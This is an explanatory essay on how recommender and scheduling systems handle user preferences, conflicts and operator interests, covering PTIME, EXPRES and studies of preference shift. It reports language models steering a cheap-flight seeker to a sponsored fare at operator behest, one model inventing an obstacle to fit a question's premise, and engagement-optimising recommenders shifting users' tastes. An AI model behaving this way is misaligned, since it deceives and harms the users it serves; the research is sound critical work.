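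They tested this on 117 simulated users with preferences drawn from ElliQ's data. ElliQ offers one activity at a time, and the session ends at the first refusal, so they measured success by activities accepted per session. With a minimum gap between repeats, ordinary Thompson sampling averaged 2.49 and the best threshold-learning versions averaged 4.58. The improvement is large, but real people are less regular than the simulated users, who had a fixed threshold for each activity and always refused before it, exactly as the algorithm assumed.

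The faster method took an average of 562 sessions to find the thresholds, which is more than nine months at two sessions a day. In a separate test on one simulated user, the researchers cut the average from 519 sessions to 299 by giving the algorithm a rough idea of each threshold in advance and trying well-liked activities first. When a limit is easy to describe, a user could also supply much of this information in a sentence, such as "don't suggest drawing more than twice a week", and greatly reduce the exploration needed.

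People may also welcome exploration when they have asked for it. Dingjan tested this with users of Muziekweb, a Dutch public music library that encourages people to broaden their taste, with eight in a pilot and 35 in the main experiment. Participants answered questions about their curiosity, the genres they knew and where in a list they wanted unfamiliar music. They then compared three grids of albums in each of three rounds. One grid followed their answers, another replaced one of those answers with an extreme value, and the third was random.

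Overall, participants significantly preferred the grid that followed their answers. They also did so in the rounds that altered where unfamiliar albums appeared and how well the system assumed they knew the genre. In the round that altered how often the system explored, the preference just missed the usual significance threshold (p ≈ 0.053). With only 35 participants, that could mean either a modest effect or none.

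Participants also marked albums that didn't suit them, an average of 1.16 among those who had chosen the personalised grid and 3.54 among those who had chosen the random one. Even in the personalised grids, about 72% of the marked albums were exploratory. These people had volunteered to hear unfamiliar music, whereas someone who asks an assistant to arrange a meeting has not volunteered for anything similar.

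How much an experiment inconveniences the user also depends on how the system presents it. The user only had to glance at a varied schedule in eighth place on PTIME's list, while a bad suggestion from ElliQ ended the session. If Alice lets her assistant book meetings without asking, an exploratory 9:00 slot becomes a meeting she has to attend or move.

### Labelled slots and user-set levels

Some designs confine exploration to a marked place, such as one slot on each page labelled as something new to try. The label tells the user why the item is there, and the separate slot keeps experiments out of the places where she expects the best recommendations. But the label may distort what the system learns, because some people will skip anything marked as new and others will open it out of curiosity. The best position for the slot isn't obvious either, as Dingjan's participants disagreed about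 whether unfamiliar albums belonged at the beginning, middle or end, and some had no preference.

A label may make a diet video less puzzling to someone who asked not to see any, but it doesn't reduce the number of violations. If one slot in ten is always exploratory and a fifth of the candidates are excluded, 20% of pages will contain an excluded item, slightly more than the 18% in the earlier example.

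Another approach is to let users set the level themselves. Dingjan's experiment included an "adventurousness" slider, which controlled how far from familiar albums the system searched, not how often it explored. The two are separate choices, since a listener might enjoy one very strange album a week but dislike a page full of slightly unfamiliar ones. On a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 was the level Dingjan predicted from each person's answers, participants chose 55 on average. The prediction was close for the group, but individual choices varied widely, and the slider moved in only one direction in each round. Dingjan also suspects that people naturally want to see what lies beyond a default setting.

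A level controls how much the system explores, but not what it explores. As the table of probabilities shows, a user who turns the rate down from 10% to 1% still has a one in three chance of seeing an excluded video within twenty pages. For firm exclusions, the system needs to remove the excluded options first and then apply the user's level to what remains. Alice could then let her assistant experiment with rooms, days and meeting lengths without receiving any 9:00 proposals. If she had only said that she would rather not meet early, a labelled early slot low on the list would be a reasonable experiment.

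## When the statement does not match what the user wants

A system that removes excluded options before it explores will keep Alice's mornings free. This helps her only if "no meetings before 10" is what she wants, and the rule could be mis-stated for any of four reasons:

- Alice misjudged her own wants. She thinks she dislikes early meetings, but what bothers her is a meeting at 11:00 that splits her morning in two.
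- The interface could not express what she meant, such as "no meetings before 10 unless it's the Singapore office".
- The software recorded the rule wrongly, for example as a mild preference for afternoons.
- Her wants have changed since she stated the rule, perhaps because her children now walk to school by themselves.

Better software can accept more detailed instructions and store them accurately. It is harder to find out whether Alice misjudged what she wanted or now wants something else, because the main evidence is her behaviour, and researchers disagree about how far to trust it.

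### What PTIME's users could not say

PTIME's users typed their meeting requests in a restricted form of English. This worked well for "prefer 3pm" or "tues afternoon". Berry and colleagues acknowledged that it worked badly for finer preferences, such as wanting a later start between 10:00 and 11:00, or else a slot soon after noon, but nothing between 11:00 and 11:30. Their interviewees rarely asked for meetings in such detail, so the team left users to apply these preferences themselves when choosing from the list. PTIME would then receive the user's choice without the reason for it.

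Berry and colleagues also left out of the model some things a user might care about, such as how much a new meeting would disturb her existing calendar and whether the day would still work if a meeting ran late. Both depend on the whole schedule, so including them would have made the search for good options too hard.

An interface can also collect preferences that people don't have. Berry and colleagues cite research in which users felt they had to fill in a field because it was there. A user with a stored preference for a particular meeting room may have entered it only because the form had a field for one.

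### How PTIME turned statements into numbers

PTIME's panels collected judgements such as "overlaps matter more to me than duration", but its search needed numbers. Its scoring formula is a 2-order Choquet integral, which has terms for single criteria and for pairs but leaves out interactions among three or more. A full Choquet integral over seven criteria needs 2⁷ = 128 coefficients, one for every possible combination, while the 2-order version needs 28. The smaller model was easier to fill in, explain and search, but it could not represent a user who accepts a short meeting only if everyone attends and it is in her own building.

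A single criterion's coefficient lies between 0 and 1, and a pair's lies between −1 and 1. A positive pair coefficient means the two criteria are complements, and a negative one means they are substitutes, so doing well on one makes the other matter less.

Suppose Alice has invited four people. She can have a full hour with two of them or 45 minutes with three. The numbers in brackets are illustrative coefficients for length, attendance and the pair:

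| Option | Length | Attendance | No interaction (0.5, 0.5, 0) | Complements (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | Substitutes (0.8, 0.8, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes, two people | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 45 minutes, three people | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The 0.60 comes from 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5, where the last 0.5 is the smaller of the two values. Without an interaction, the options tie. If length and attendance are complements, the balanced option scores higher because the weaker value limits the bonus, but if they are substitutes, the full hour makes up for the missing people.

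Alice never entered any of these coefficients. PTIME inferred those for single criteria from the groups into which she sorted the criteria, and those for pairs from the criteria's positions relative to each other. It then calculated all 28 with a linear program, a standard method for finding numbers that satisfy a set of inequalities. Alice could therefore report accurately that length and attendance both matter to her and still get a model that ranked these two meetings in the wrong order. Berry and colleagues were exploring ways to ask about interactions more directly, though this would have required more effort from users.

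### What happened to contradictory statements

Sometimes no set of numbers fits everything a user has said. For example, Alice's answers might imply that length matters more than location, location more than attendance, and attendance more than length. In such cases, PTIME loosened or removed statements, without telling the user, until the linear program had a solution.

Removing any one of Alice's three statements makes the other two consistent, but each removal puts a different criterion first. For example, length ranks first if the software drops "attendance over length", while location ranks first if it drops "length over location". Berry and colleagues treated the best way to relax an inconsistent model as a research topic beyond the scope of their paper.

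No one could tell from the final weights that Alice had ever made the discarded statement. For individual meeting requests, PTIME did display its interpretation, under the words "You entered". But a mistake in the general preferences can affect every later ranking, while a misread request affects only one meeting.

### How well the stored preferences matched the real ones

The preference weights that PTIME elicited from users correlated only weakly with their "true" preferences and did no demonstrably better than random weights, yet users were satisfied with its suggestions from the start. Berry and colleagues concluded that a poor preference model did not make users less satisfied in typical use. A designer therefore can't take users' satisfaction as evidence that the system has recorded their preferences correctly.

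The results also don't show that asking users was pointless. The study had few subjects and little data, and some requests were so easy to satisfy that almost any model would have done well on them. The team had no reliable way to find out what people actually preferred. If users took the first acceptable option, as the team suspected, their choices are weak evidence of whether a model is accurate.

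### The case for trusting choices

People often have limited insight into their own preferences. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) draws on decades of psychological research to argue that people know the result of an intuitive decision, such as that one plate of nachos is better than another, but often not how they reached it. It also concludes that simply replacing behaviour with stated preferences would not solve the problem. By this reasoning, Alice can reliably say that she prefers Tuesday at 9:00 to Thursday at 16:00, but her rule about mornings is a theory about herself and could be wrong.

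Choices also involve trade-offs that general statements leave out. Alice gives up nothing by saying she wants no early meetings. But when she turns one down, she may have to wait a week or meet without Bob, so her decision shows how much she cares about the rule.

Recommending from behaviour has also worked well in practice. *Behaviorism is Not Enough* (Ekstrand and Willemsen, 2016) argues for listening to users more, but accepts that implicit feedback is far more plentiful than explicit feedback and that users often respond better to recommendations based on it. The paper cites Amatriain's view, based on experience at Netflix and elsewhere, that implicit signals beat explicit ones "almost always". It also agrees that if a user says one thing and does another because she doesn't understand her own desires, a system will serve her well by ignoring what she says.

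### The case for trusting statements

Ekstrand and Willemsen also suggest that the mismatch may arise because the user is unhappy with her behaviour and wants to change it. Recommendations based on that behaviour will then reinforce it. They repeat a warning from Neil Hunt of Netflix that the company's main measure, whether people watch, cannot distinguish a user who gets value from the service from one who is addicted to it. Accurate predictions don't remove this problem, because an addict's behaviour may be very predictable.

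A user may also have had no good alternative. If Alice could only choose between 9:00 and a slot during the school run, her three early meetings show that she disliked 9:00 less, not that she has stopped minding early meetings.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl out of reach. The host would be right to refill a bowl of salad, but can't tell from the empty crisp bowl alone whether to refill it or move it.

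Their mathematical model divides the user into an impulsive "system 1" and a reflective "system 2". Each item she views has an average value v to system 2, and costs her W, the value of what she could have been doing instead. After each item, there is a probability q that system 2 still wants more. There is also a probability p, which they call moreishness, that the item pulls her on to the next one regardless. If she uses the platform at all, the expected results are:

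- items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
- net value to her = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first part covers the time when she wants to be there, and the second covers the time after she would rather have left. With v = 2 and W = 1, the model gives:

| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds her interest longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
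| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| More moreish still | 0.8 | 0.833 | 10 | 0 |

A session of ten items can be worth 10 or 0 to the user, and the platform records the same session length in both cases. If p rises any further, she is better off staying away, so her use falls from its maximum to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this may explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

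The platform in this model aims only to make its users happy, so the failure doesn't depend on greed. Engagement doesn't always work against the user either, because if moreish content is also more valuable, engagement and value rise together up to a point. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that system 2's preferences are the user's real ones. Someone who thinks that the Alice who keeps watching is just as much Alice as the one who regrets it later would reject that assumption, and the mathematics can't settle who is right.

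### Reading aims from inconsistent choices

A more sophisticated learner might recover people's aims from their behaviour by allowing for temptation. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built one that assumes hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses value steeply over the first short delay and more slowly after that. If a reward d days away keeps 1/(1 + d) of its value, $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 now, so a person prefers $100 today. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 now and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so she prefers the $110. She will therefore plan to wait for the larger sum, then take the smaller one when it becomes available.

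In the test scenarios, a person walks through a small grid of streets looking for food. One walker heads for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and stops there instead. Another takes a longer route to the café that avoids the shop. The model can explain the first walk as a temptation the walker didn't foresee, and the second as an attempt to avoid that temptation.

Someone ate doughnuts on two occasions and went to the café on one. From these choices, the model that allowed for temptation inferred a probability of only 0.59 that the person preferred the café. A version without temptation inferred that the person preferred doughnuts. The inferred preference therefore depended on whether the designer had assumed that people can give in to temptation.

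Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to explain the two walks, and the participants rated temptation the most plausible explanation for both. But they had seen earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. A recommender that has seen only Alice's choices may lack this background, which Alice could supply in a sentence.

### An experiment with ideal preferences

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when a system recommends what people would ideally want. The researchers first showed 898 people 52 social media posts of news articles and asked how much they "actually" wanted to read each article and how much they would "ideally" want to. They used the answers to train models to predict both of a person's ratings for ten of the articles from that person's responses to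 the other 42.

In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants responded to the 42 posts. Each then received one recommendation, based on predicted actual preferences, on predicted ideal preferences or on chance. They could choose to read the recommended article or a random one from the set of ten, but for the final questions everyone read the recommended article. Both kinds of personalised recommendation beat the random ones on every measure. The main comparison covered the 2,504 people for whom the actual and ideal recommendations differed:

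| Measure | Actual | Ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again (out of 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People who were recommended the articles they ideally wanted felt better off and said they would pay about 19% more per month for the service. But people more often chose the articles they actually wanted and enjoyed them more, so the results offer some support to both sides of the argument.

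The experiment did not directly compare behaviour with statements, because the team trained both models on people's statements about what they wanted. It also involved a single article, and nobody had to pay the price they named. It is still unclear whether people would stay with an "ideal" feed for months, when they choose its articles less often and enjoy them less.

### Evidence from social media feeds

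Studies of real feeds suggest that engagement is a poor guide to what users say they value. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed. The ranking amplified emotionally charged tweets that were hostile to the other political side, and users did not prefer the political tweets it selected. Stanford (2026) described a study of X in which researchers scored posts and users on the same scale of values. The "For You" feed was more likely to boost posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them.

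Milli and colleagues found that ranking tweets by stated preferences reduced hostile content but might also show people more of what they already agree with. The X study's researchers built a browser extension that re-ranks posts by the user's stated values, and one of them warned of the same risk.

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with unreliable sources. People may exaggerate their good taste when they talk about themselves, so the researchers asked participants to design a feed for a fictional person instead. Participants chose more reliable sources than an engagement-based feed offered, but also included entertainment and topics that matched the fictional person's interests. The study can't show how common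 the gap between stated preferences and behaviour is, because the researchers excluded people who didn't have one.

Platforms have started to combine the two kinds of evidence. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asked viewers how well individual videos matched their interests. Viewers agreed with only 48.3% of the matches that Meta's earlier rules had identified. Meta then trained a model on the answers and added it to the ranking. *Retentive Relevance* (2025) reports that a similar survey-based score increased engagement and retention on a social media platform. Asking users can therefore improve even the behavioural measures that platforms already track, though an increase in engagement doesn't prove that people are better off.

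### When the recommender causes the change

Even if Alice's behaviour shows a real change in taste, the system may have helped to cause it. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) describes several ways this could happen. One is mere exposure, the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. In an experiment the paper cites, each additional viewing of a product shape raised its attractiveness by an average of 0.2 points on a seven-point scale.

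Curmei and colleagues' simplest model moves a user's taste a fixed fraction of the way towards each item she sees. If that fraction is 5%, 14 showings of similar items close about half the gap between her original taste and those items. Repetition can also have the opposite effect. In another experiment, people's liking for a song fell 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute into it. Curmei and colleagues present their models as a starting point that still needs testing on real recommenders.

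A recommender's predictions can shift users' ratings too, so asking users what they like doesn't guarantee evidence independent of the system. *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments in which researchers secretly raised or lowered the predicted ratings shown to users. Changing the prediction by one star moved the user's own rating by about 0.35 stars in the same direction. Adding a star to a song's predicted rating also raised the price people would pay by almost 20%, even when they had to listen to a sample first.

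Suppose Alice would otherwise give a film three stars, but the system predicts four and shows her the prediction. She will give it 3.35 on average, so the system's error looks like 0.65 stars instead of one, and the system learns from a rating that its own prediction raised. Researchers tested seven display designs, and none removed the effect completely. Lists of recommended items without predicted ratings had no discernible effect on ratings.

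A field experiment on a short-video platform shows how a company can create the behaviour its system learns from. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign in which the platform boosted videos of celebrities telling people to go to bed, between 1:00 and 5:00, for a randomly chosen group. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18% during the campaign week, and the increase lasted for weeks after the boost ended.

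Luo and colleagues think the campaign revealed an existing appetite for celebrity videos. The recommender had rarely shown such videos to some users, so it had little chance to learn that they liked them. When the campaign showed them the videos, they responded, and the system began to recommend related content. The researchers describe this as a correction towards users' true preferences, but that assumes users wanted what they watched. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, longer sessions could equally mean that the new videos were harder to stop watching. Usage data can't show whether people were glad to find the videos or regretted watching them.

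This makes it risky to give learned preferences more weight over time, as PTIME's blending formula did. If recommendations have shaped Alice's recent choices, the system's influence may outweigh her earlier instruction. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) warns that a recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement has an incentive to shift users' preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. Systems that optimise only for the next click have no such incentive but can still shift preferences by accident. The paper proposes predicting these shifts before deployment and keeping them within limits considered safe.

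### Preferences about preferences

Some of the changes that a recommender causes in users' preferences are welcome. A listener may be delighted that a music service taught her to enjoy opera. Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that a designer can't tell welcome changes from unwelcome ones by cause and effect alone. The designer also needs to know the user's meta-preferences, which are preferences about her own preferences.

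Someone may enjoy a film as a guilty pleasure but wish she didn't, or dislike mushrooms but wish she enjoyed them. People also care about how their tastes change. Alice might be happy to become a morning person by trying a few early meetings she had agreed to, but object if her assistant had nudged her into it without telling her.

Ashton and Franklin expect meta-preferences to be more stable than ordinary ones. Passing a fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy, though a serious illness might change both. They suggest that a system could tell users how a recommendation might affect their tastes and ask for consent, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. But they concede that a system could also try to change users' meta-preferences, which would make its changes to their other preferences look legitimate.

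Asking what Alice would want if she were fully informed and had time to think does not avoid these problems. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) points out that this standard already contains meta-preferences, because it assumes that she wants information and reflection to decide the matter, and someone who values spontaneity might not.

The answer also depends on the kind of change. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes learning about one's existing desires from changing one's values. If Alice discovers that early meetings never bothered her, her old rule was mistaken and the assistant can aim for what she wanted all along. If she used to value slow mornings and now values her career more, the rule was right when she made it, and there may be no single underlying preference for the assistant to find.

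*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences a system should serve, and suggests that there may be no definitive answer. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes constraints on how a system may change people, including limits on its influence and a requirement that people would endorse the change on reflection. It acknowledges that these are normative choices and that others could be reasonable. It also argues that the requirements should be stricter for systems with more influence, so a feed that takes up someone's evenings would face stricter ones than an assistant that books meetings.

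## When the request cannot be met or another aim comes first

Even if Alice's rule describes exactly what she wants and her assistant has stored it correctly, the assistant can rank the 9:00 slot first. Bob and Chris may have no later time in common, the assistant may have put Chris's preferences ahead of hers, or the company that runs the assistant may have interests of its own.

### A meeting that won't fit

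PTIME's designers anticipated this problem. In an example from Berry and colleagues, Alice wants to meet Bob and Chris for 90 minutes next Tuesday afternoon, but the three have no such time free. Some users would rather shorten the meeting to 60 minutes. Others, including Alice, would keep the full 90 minutes and meet on Tuesday morning. Most people would want to see both options, with their preferred one first.

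Moving the meeting to the morning may break Alice's rule against starting before 10:00. Suppose the meeting has to happen on Tuesday and she is free all day. Bob is free from 9:00 to 10:30 and from 13:00 to 15:00, and Chris from 9:00 to 11:00 and from 14:00 to 16:00. Alice also requires 90 minutes and both colleagues present, but she can meet any two of these three requirements, not all of them.

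| Alice gives up | Meeting she can have |
|---|---|
| The full 90 minutes | 14:00–15:00 with both |
| One colleague | 13:00–14:30 with Bob |
| Her morning rule | 9:00–10:30 with both |

The three requirements form a minimal unsatisfiable set, or minimal conflict. No schedule satisfies all three, but removing any one makes it possible to satisfy the other two. An assistant that shows Alice only the 9:00 slot can cite a real conflict, but it has also decided for her which requirement matters least.

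### How software finds the conflict

A simple method, the deletion filter, removes one requirement at a time and checks whether a schedule exists without it. Suppose Alice has also asked for a room with a screen, and such a room is free all day.

1. Without the room, there is still no solution, so the software discards that requirement for good.
2. Without the 90 minutes, 14:00 works, so the software puts the requirement back.
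3. Without one of the colleagues, 13:00 works, so it puts that requirement back too.
4. Without the morning rule, 9:00 works, so the rule also goes back.

The three requirements that remain form the conflict. *QUICKXPLAIN* (Junker, 2004) sped up this kind of search by dividing the requirements into groups. The method also considers which requirements matter most to the user, because a request may contain several conflicts and she will want to hear about the important ones.

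Reporting only one conflict can mislead Alice. Suppose nobody may book the room for more than an hour. Her requirements for 90 minutes and for that room now also conflict with each other, but the deletion filter, working in the same order, still discards the room requirement first and reports the same three requirements. Alice gives up her morning rule, then finds that the 9:00 meeting doesn't fit either.

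To avoid this, the software can look for a minimal correction set. This is a group of requirements, no larger than necessary, that can be dropped to make the rest of the request possible. Alice could shorten the meeting, or give up the room and either her rule or one colleague. *A Logic-Based Framework for Explainable Agent Scheduling Problems* (Vasileiou, Xu and Yeoh, 2023) uses conflicts to answer "why?" and correction sets to answer "how could this be fixed?"

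### Impossible, or only worse

"No other time was possible" is a stronger claim than "other times scored lower", and a system can check which is true. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2026) adds the user's wish to the original problem and requires the new solution to be at least as good as the old one. If the wish conflicts with the fixed rules alone, it was impossible. If the conflict also involves the quality requirement, the wish was possible but would have produced a worse result by the system's own measure. If there is no conflict, the system could have granted the wish without making the result worse by that measure.

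A language model may explain a schedule incorrectly if it has no solver to help. Lera-Leri and colleagues asked one why a degree plan did not put a programming course in semester 3. Its answer was that this would break the prerequisites of other courses, but the change was allowed and the resulting plan would have been just as good. The answer followed the question's mistaken assumption that there must be an obstacle.

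This was a single example. In their main test, the researchers always gave the model, GPT-4o, the conflict that a solver had found. When they also showed it how the constraints were related, its explanations of degree plans mentioned 84% of the relevant reasons, compared with 64% when it had only a list. Newer models still have trouble with the underlying task. In *SCHEDBench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced schedules that broke no constraint for 61.5% of 470 problems on one version of the test. Its success rate ranged from 98% on one family of problems to under 5% on another. A time that works for Alice may therefore exist even when such a model fails to find one.

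Current calendar products can give much vaguer explanations than this research makes possible. Google's *Better time suggestions for meeting with your colleagues using Gemini* (2026) describes a feature that considers colleagues' availability, time zones, working hours and existing conflicts. When the feature offers no times, Google refers users to a help page with general reasons, such as an event longer than eight hours or too many attendees. Alice can't tell from such reasons which of her own requirements she would have to relax.

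### EXPRES and the desk on Thursday

Often a schedule that suits the user exists, but it would leave someone else worse off. J.P. Morgan faced many such cases during the Covid-19 pandemic, when social distancing left its offices with fewer desks than employees. *Explaining Preference-driven Schedules* (Pozanco, Mosca and colleagues, 2022) presents EXPRES, a system that explains to an employee why the best available schedule did not give her what she asked for.

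The bank ranked four types of request, from most to least important:

1. a minimum number of days in the office each week
2. a desk on the day of an important meeting
3. a desk on the same day as a colleague from the same working group
4. a preferred weekday

The scheduler finds the schedules that satisfy the most requests of the first type. Among those, it keeps those that satisfy the most requests of the second type, and so on down the list. Unlike in a weighted sum, no number of preferred weekdays can outweigh a single meeting.

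In the worked example, eight employees share five desks. Edith asked for Thursday, her preferred weekday, but did not get it. EXPRES has to explain why each of the five people with a desk that day has one. A valid reason cites a satisfied request from that person that bears on their Thursday desk and ranks at least as high as Edith's.

Most of the five have several such requests, so EXPRES chooses among them with a mixed-integer linear program, which is like the linear program in PTIME except that some variables must be whole numbers. Each possible reason has a variable x, which is 1 if the explanation uses the reason and 0 if it doesn't. The program minimises

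Σ (rank of the cited request × x)

while using exactly one valid reason for each desk. Rank 1 is the most important, so the program picks the weightiest justification available. For Edith, it cites minimum days for three colleagues, a meeting for one and a working group for one, which adds up to 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 8. The colleague with the meeting also had a working-group request. Citing that instead would give a total of 9, so it would be a valid explanation but not the best.

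An unmet request usually has many valid explanations. In simulations with ten employees, unmet weekday requests had an average of 44.5, and two explanations of the same decision typically differed in two or three of their five reasons. EXPRES therefore gives a justification that is consistent with the bank's ranking, not a record of how the scheduler reached the result. A cited request may also have the same rank as the unmet one. Another equally good schedule might then have satisfied the employee, so it would be wrong to tell her that her colleagues' requests were more important.

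### Protecting colleagues, and testing the explanations

Edith's explanation contains information about other people. EXPRES groups the reasons by type and can remove the names, so she reads that three people needed the day to reach their minimum and one had a meeting. If the meeting is confidential, the system can cite the working group instead. But Edith may be able to find out who sat at the five desks on Thursday, and in a team of eight she could soon guess who had the meeting.

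Pozanco and colleagues ran two user studies at the bank. In the first, ten managers and assistants who had used the scheduling tool wrote explanations for two fictitious employees, one in a team of eight and one in a team of twenty. They averaged just over three minutes per explanation, while EXPRES took less than a second. None of their explanations gave a valid reason for every desk, and in one the writer wrongly claimed that Edith had not asked for the date.

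In the second study, 28 employees whose schedules came from the tool saw six explanations for each case, three from EXPRES and three from the managers and assistants. Each participant picked the three most satisfying.

| | Small team | Large team |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that went to EXPRES | 55 of 84 | 51 of 84 |
| Choices that went to human explanations | 29 of 84 | 33 of 84 |
| Participants who picked the top-ranked EXPRES explanation | 22 of 28 | 23 of 28 |

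The most popular human explanation, that too many people had wanted the same day, was also the vaguest. Seventeen of the 28 picked it for the small team, so many people were content with very little detail. The researchers had selected the human explanations for variety, not quality, which favors EXPRES in the comparison. The participants were also judging explanations of why a stranger did not get the Thursday they wanted, and the study did not test whether an explanation made anyone happier with their own schedule.

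*Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions* (Zehtabi, Pozanco and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that solves the problem again with the unmet wish granted and shows what everyone else would gain or lose. In a study, 207 computer science students each received a deliberately bad result in an imaginary problem, such as sharing storage space. In the storage problem, satisfaction averaged 1.52 out of 5 before any explanation. It was 1.58 among students who then read "Sorry, this is what the algorithm generated" and 2.77 among those who saw the full list of gains and losses. The desire to complain fell from 4.32 to 4.11 with the apology and to 2.97 with the list.

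The full list names the people who would lose out, a privacy problem that Zehtabi and colleagues left for later work. Vasileiou and colleagues address it when the system chooses an explanation. Their software records which facts each employee may know and looks for the explanation that reveals the fewest private facts. Of the 60 people they asked to choose, 83.4% preferred an explanation that cited only a public rule to one that named a colleague and her private constraint.

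However, only 54% of those who preferred the public rule were satisfied with it. For example, a rule that two employees can't have the same shift on the same day explains why one of them had to miss out, but not why it was this employee rather than the other, which is probably what the employee wanted to know.

### When the operator gains

J.P. Morgan chose the ranking that cost Edith her Thursday. An explanation that her colleagues had "more important" requests makes the bank's priorities sound like facts about the colleagues. Still, employees can at least find out what the ranking is. Feeds, shops and chatbots can build the operator's aims into a score that users never see:

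score = (1 − λ) × match with the user + λ × value to the operator

The value to the operator might be advertising revenue, time spent on the service or the chance to clear surplus stock, and λ is its weight. Suppose a shopper has asked to see less leather, and the shop treats this as a soft constraint. In the illustrative numbers below, the match of 0.72 for the leather shoes already includes a penalty for going against her request.

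| Shoes | Match | Value to shop | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 0.05 | Score, λ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canvas | 0.80 | 0 | 0.800 | 0.760 | 0.720 |
| Leather, promoted | 0.72 | 1 | 0.720 | 0.734 | 0.748 |

The leather pair ranks first once λ passes 0.08 / 1.08, or about 7%. Even a weight this small can change the top recommendation when the leading options have close scores, as they often do in a large catalogue. Treating her request as a hard constraint would keep the leather pair from ranking first at any λ.

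The operator's aim can affect a recommendation without being a separate term in the score. If "match" means the predicted chance that a user will keep watching, it already includes the operator's interest in engagement. A shop may leave out a sold-out pair because it can't meet the request, or promote a pair it has too many of for its own benefit, and the shopper may see the same "you might also like" in both cases. Promotion can also be meant to help users, as when the short-video platform boosted celebrities' bedtime messages, apparently to get people to sleep.

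Some of the clearest experimental evidence now comes from chatbots. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes a study by Addison Wu and colleagues of 23 leading language models. Most of the models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative when the operator's instructions gently favoured it. This violates the stated preference of a traveller who has asked for a cheap flight. *Just Ask for a Table* then tested four short requests that a user could add to the conversation. The most effective one cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. The models could evidently pick the better flight, but had passed it over because of the operator's instructions. These experiments used invented operators, so they don't show how often commercial assistants do this.

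Designers are also working on ways to sell such influence openly. *LERA* (2026) proposes an auction for advertisements in chatbots that combines a language model's estimate of relevance with advertisers' bids. The argument for this design is that it keeps the model's good judgement of what suits the user while letting advertisers pay for placement. Operators can also argue that advertising can fund a free service and that promotion can give a new seller a first chance to be seen. These are good reasons to show advertisements, but they don't justify letting an advertisement displace the option a user asked for or look like ordinary advice.

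### What a user could accept

Alice could accept a 9:00 meeting if the conflict is real and she decides what to give up. She might prefer an hour at 14:00, and an assistant that has found all three ways to resolve the conflict has no good reason to show her only one.

Edith has less to choose from, because the desks are gone. She might still accept the rule that denied her the day. If she didn't know whose requests would clash next week, she could reasonably agree that meetings should come before preferred weekdays, since the same rule will protect her own meetings. This argument depends on everyone sharing the losses. If Edith loses her Thursday every week while others keep theirs, the rule is bad for her, and EXPRES would not reveal the pattern because it explains one schedule at a time.

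Someone who uses a free service might also accept labelled advertisements next to her results. But a traveller who asked for a cheap flight is very unlikely to agree, on reflection, to pay double because the airline had paid the chatbot's operator. The arrangement works only as long as she doesn't know about it, because otherwise she could book the cheaper flight.

Revealing a paid preference may cost the operator money, which gives it a reason to keep quiet that is mostly absent in the other cases. Apart from privacy, a scheduler has little to lose by showing Alice that Chris is busy, and participants in Zehtabi and colleagues' study complained less once they saw what others stood to lose. The evidence that operators keep quiet about paid preferences is mainly this incentive, since outsiders rarely see λ or what each item is worth to the operator.

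A blended score also makes it easy to leave the payment out of the explanation without saying anything false. The shop could tell the shopper it is showing her leather shoes because she recently looked at similar ones. Her browsing may well account for most of the 0.72, but without the promotion the canvas pair would have come first.

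## Finding the cause of a particular violation

A shopper can't tell from her screen whether a promotion put leather shoes at the top of her list, and Alice can't tell why a 9:00 slot is at the top of hers. Someone with access to the system can often tell by replaying the decision with one thing changed at a time. Finding the cause of a particular violation is called attribution, and it depends on records the system makes when it decides.

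### What to record at decision time

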